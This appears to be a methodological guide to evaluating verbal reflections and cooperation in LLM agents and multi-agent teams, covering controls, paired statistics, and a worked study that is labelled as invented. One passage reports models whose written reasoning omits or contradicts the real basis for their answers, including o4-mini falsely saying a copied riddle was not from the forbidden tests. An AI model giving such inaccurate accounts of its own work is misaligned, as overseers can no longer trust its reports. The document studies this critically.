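An irrelevant reflection may harm performance, for example by sending an agent to look for a staff sheet that doesn't exist. A relevant reflection might then do better simply because the irrelevant one did harm, so researchers also need to compare it with giving the agent the score alone. In a team, they can also swap reflections between agents. If the counter does just as well with the booker's reflection, the gain doesn't come from advice written for the counter's role.

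The first prompt needs to contain the same task information as the feedback prompt, because otherwise the added information could cause the gain. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined a writing task on which an earlier study had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67. In that study, the feedback prompt gave the model more information about the task than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put that information in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

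### What retries and irrelevant reflections have shown

Verbal feedback does not consistently beat plain retries. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents six trials at computer tasks and compared three methods of verbal feedback with retrying from scratch. Across six combinations of model and environment, Reflexion had a higher estimated success rate than retrying in four, a second method did in five, and the third did in two. The second method still lowered one model's success rate in a simulated shop from 50% to 45%.

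Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. The system identified the faulty questions, and the models replaced them with or without a reflection. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, averaged over four kinds of second attempt. Retrying without a reflection worked about as well as using reflections written as keywords or step-by-step instructions. Reflections that explained the fault worked better overall, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models.

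Among second attempts that failed, 85% had the same type of fault as the first attempt, compared with about 75% expected by chance. This is hard to reconcile with the models having understood their mistakes. However, other language models judged the questions, and they agreed only moderately with human raters.

The result was more favourable in competition mathematics. *SRPO* (2026) replaced reflections with ones from other problems, and performance on the AIME 2024 test fell back to the baseline. GPT-4 classified 200 matched and mismatched pairs and judged that 78–91% of the matched reflections contained information relevant to the problem, compared with 8–15% of the mismatched ones. The content of the reflections therefore seems to have mattered in this test.

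*ReGRPO* (2026) made the same comparison for numeric training. It trained agents to use tools, first with a numeric reward alone and then with free-form reflections as well. The reflections raised accuracy by 0.83 points on one benchmark and 2.46 on another. Giving the reflections a fixed format and linking them to the corrections that followed added about 2 more points on each.

### Being told which answers were wrong

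Agents have a large advantage if they know which answers to change. Huang and colleagues tested models with and without this information, allowing up to two rounds of self-correction.

| Model and test | First answer | With knowledge of which answers were wrong | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
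| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Telling a model which of its answers are wrong protects the correct ones from revision, and it also lets the model succeed by elimination on a multiple-choice test. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a program that replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers by guessing twice among the other four would correct half of them. That would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning, only 1.8 points below the self-correction result.

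The models in this experiment are old, but the advantage comes from the design of the test, so newer models would have it too. COPPER's teams had the same advantage.

To measure performance without access to the correct answers, researchers should run the system the way it will be used, letting the agents decide whether to revise and when to stop. They should score only the final answer, but also count how many wrong answers the revisions fixed and how many correct ones they broke. If the deployed system will have a partial check, such as a set of software tests, the experiment should use that check instead of the correct answers.

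Training can reasonably use correct answers or an external verifier, but the final test still has to match the conditions of use. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) trains a model on failures that an external verifier has flagged. For mathematics, *R³L* (2026) compares an attempt with the correct answer and writes guidance on the type of error without revealing the answer.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a case study in which ChatGPT reflected on its answers without any hints about whether they were correct. Reflection raised its performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and lowered it on HotPotQA. Reflection was more often harmful when the model's first answers were reliably correct.

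### How many problems a test needs

Suppose one version solves 58 of 100 problems and another solves 54 of a different 100. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of

4 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 100) ≈ 4 ± 14

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 18. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, each version would need

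(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.54 × 0.46) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,400 problems

A paired test, in which both versions attempt the same problems, usually needs far fewer problems. Those that both versions solve, or that both fail, don't help show which version is better, so leaving them out removes most of the variation due to difficulty. The test needs each version's result on every problem, not just the totals of 58 and 54, because several patterns of agreement can produce those totals.

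| Solved only by the first version | Solved only by the second | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Problems needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | −1.5 to 9.5 | 390 |
| 14 | 10 | −5.6 to 13.6 | 1,180 |
| 24 | 20 | −9.0 to 17.0 | 2,160 |

On a test of only 100 problems, a difference of 4 problems would not be statistically significant, even with a paired test. Even if the first version solved every problem the second did and 4 more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

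Tran and Kiela published the counts needed for a paired test. Of 1,175 difficult questions, a single Gemini-2.5-Flash agent and a team both solved 265, only the single agent solved 124, only the team solved 72, and neither solved 714. The single agent was ahead by 4.4 percentage points, with a paired 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.7. Treating the results as independent would widen the interval to 0.7 to 8.2.

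Repeated runs help measure random variation, but they don't add new tasks. Yang and Shi ran each of 50 tasks three times and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. Similarly, when agents influence each other, a simulated society of 20 agents provides only one independent result, so a test of cooperation needs many societies.

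Researchers should also name the main comparison in advance. With four independent comparisons and no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 19%.

### Is the reflection only a plausible story?

A reflection can sound right and have no effect on the next attempt. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the reflection's main claim and seeing whether the agent acts differently. The counter's useful reflection from the school trip, about the staff sheet it had missed, could be tested this way.

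| Change | What should happen if the agent uses the claim |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing its meaning | The counter still opens the staff sheet |
| Delete the references to the staff sheet and to adding up every sheet | The counter opens it less often |
| Replace them with "The pupils' sheet covers everyone" | The counter rarely opens it |

Each version needs several runs from the same starting point. It is better to record whether the counter opens the sheet as well as whether the order is correct, because the booker might correct the total or reach the right number by accident.

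This shows whether the agent uses the claim, but not whether the claim is true. The spare-coach rule changes the booker's orders even though it is a false diagnosis. To test a diagnosis, researchers can remove the supposed cause without giving the agent any reflection. If the counter succeeds once pupils and staff are on one sheet, the missing sheet was probably the problem.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, changed agents' memories in this way. Some memories were full records of successful attempts, and others were short lessons, which are closer to reflections. Agents did worse on most tasks when the researchers removed or replaced the records, but changing the lessons often made little difference. The same pattern appeared in a multi-agent system, including with GPT-5.2.

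One of the systems, ReasoningBank, stored only lessons. Removing them lowered its success rate on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols did little harm. The presence of a block of text may therefore have been enough to produce the gain, but a test that only removed the lessons would have made their content seem responsible.

Zhao and colleagues mostly measured task success, so they could have missed changes in how the agents worked. Some tests were also small. Replacing the lessons with symbols changed the score from 62 to 64 on one set of 100 questions and from 48 to 45 on another, which doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

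Lessons can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Before storing a lesson, *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) tests it by replaying the decision it came from. A lesson could raise or lower the probability of either a successful or a failed action. It could also make an action more likely without changing the agent's first choice, so a test that records only the chosen action may miss the lesson's effect.

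Similar doubts apply to the reasoning that models write while working on an answer. Weatherhead and colleagues cite earlier work, including the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as showing that a model can answer correctly while its explanation omits or contradicts the basis for the answer. In their own experiment, o4-mini had to avoid copying items from certain tests. It wrote that a riddle about lily pads was not in those tests, although the riddle is a well-known item from them, and it used the riddle again on its second attempt.

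Reflective passages in a model's reasoning may be unnecessary. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reduced how often models reflected and cut total reasoning tokens by up to 43.2% without losing accuracy. The presence of reflections in a correct solution is therefore weak evidence that they produced it, although this result doesn't show that the omitted reflections were false.

### Tests for cooperation

A higher team score doesn't show that agents have learned to cooperate in general. Five further tests address other explanations.

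Pairing the agents with agents from other teams, or with a different model, shows whether their skill at cooperating transfers to partners they didn't learn with.

An agent may have learned to choose any option called "cooperate", regardless of what that option does. To test this, researchers can swap the names of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma while leaving the payoffs attached to the original acts. An agent that has learned only the word will then defect, because defection is now called "cooperate".

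Feedback might make an agent cooperate with anyone, so the tests should include a partner that defects. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates for ten rounds with a constant defector earns nothing, while one that stops cooperating after the first defection earns 9. The partner should later start cooperating, to show whether the agent will cooperate again.

Researchers can remove the feedback in two steps. They first switch off the critic but leave its earlier messages in the agents' memory, then delete those messages and start a new game. If cooperation falls after the first step, it depended on continuing criticism. If it falls only after the second, the stored messages or the history of the game sustained it. If it never falls, training may have changed the models' weights, or the agents may have been cooperative from the start. A group that never received feedback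 would help distinguish these two cases.

In a common-interest task, a single agent with the same token budget as the whole team may do as well as the team. Comparing the team with a single agent doesn't work for a social dilemma, because an agent that controls both players has no conflict of interest to overcome.

### How teams fail and when they help

Teams often perform worse than single agents when the budgets are equal. Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team on questions that require several facts. Except at the smallest budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The main team passed messages from one agent to the next, which gave it more chances to lose information. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single Gemini agent was right, the correct answer had appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

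When the researchers masked or replaced 70% of the input tokens at random, the result changed, and the team did better than the single agent. Dividing the work may therefore help when the relevant information is hard to pick out.

Comparing debate with a single answer has a similar problem, because debate uses more responses. Huang and colleagues found that three GPT-3.5 agents scored 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. The debate used nine responses, and a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

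*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computation. A team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where the work is easy to divide. A team of independent agents scored 70.0% lower than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Both percentages are relative to the single agent's score.

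Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents but 4.4-fold in teams whose coordinator checked their work. A critic could similarly improve a team by catching errors before they spread, without teaching the agents anything. Removing the critic after the learning phase would distinguish this effect from learning by the agents.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that using a team stops improving results once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. Yang and Shi tested this rule on simulated customer service, using a team made up of a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser. They point out that the statistical effect behind the rule disappears after correcting for related results. In their main analysis, the team did worse than a single agent by 28 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 12 to 44. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team did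 worse by 13 and 22 points.

The team often ran out of tokens or failed to act. Without a token limit, it at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team also had a design fault. Its coordinator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out exactly as written only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders to change records. Yang and Shi report this fault as a departure from their preregistered plan. The results are therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

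The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. In one case, the team tied with the single agent under one customer model but led by 10 points under another. A test of feedback that uses simulated partners should therefore use more than one model to play them.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder than counting failures because, as Qi and colleagues note, one invented fact or misdirected message can pass through several rounds and hide where the problem began. According to Kim and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement). Recording the type of each failure before and after feedback can show whether the feedback fixed the problem the critic described or a different one.

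### A checklist and an invented study

Suppose a developer claims that written reflections help the counter and the booker order the right number of coaches. The developer tests this on 500 new trips and allows two orders per trip, except in the version without feedback.

| Version | Correct orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 300 | 60% |
| Plain retry | 335 | 67% |
| Score alone | 345 | 69% |
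| Irrelevant reflection | 340 | 68% |
| Real reflection | 370 | 74% |
| Single agent with real reflections | 375 | 75% |

The completed checklist might look like this.

| Question | Answer in the invented study |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Real reflections lead to more correct orders than the score alone |
| What is the outcome? | The exact number of coaches, on trips that played no part in writing the prompts |
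| Are the budgets equal? | Every version has a limit of 6,000 written tokens per trip, and the developer reports actual use and calls |
| Is the test large enough? | Yes: about 470 paired trips give 80% power to detect 5 points if the versions disagree on 15% of trips |
| What is the main result? | Only the real reflection succeeded on 45 trips and only the score alone on 20, a gain of 5 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.1) |
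| Does the agent use the reflection? | The counter opens the staff sheet in 90% of runs, 88% after rewording and 35% after deletion of the key claim |
| What happens without an outcome check? | 302 correct orders, compared with 300 for a single attempt |
| Does it work with new partners? | 71% correct with a booker based on another model |
| Does cooperation survive changed payoffs, a defector and removal of the feedback? | Not tested, so the developer makes no claim about social dilemmas or lasting cooperation |
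| Does a single agent do as well? | Yes: it is 1 point ahead (95% interval −3 to 5) |

The developer could have advertised a gain of 14 points, from 60% to 74%. But the reflections add only 5 points over the score alone, and those 5 depend on someone checking the first order. The reflections help this team, but the developer could replace the team with a single agent and probably lose little or nothing.
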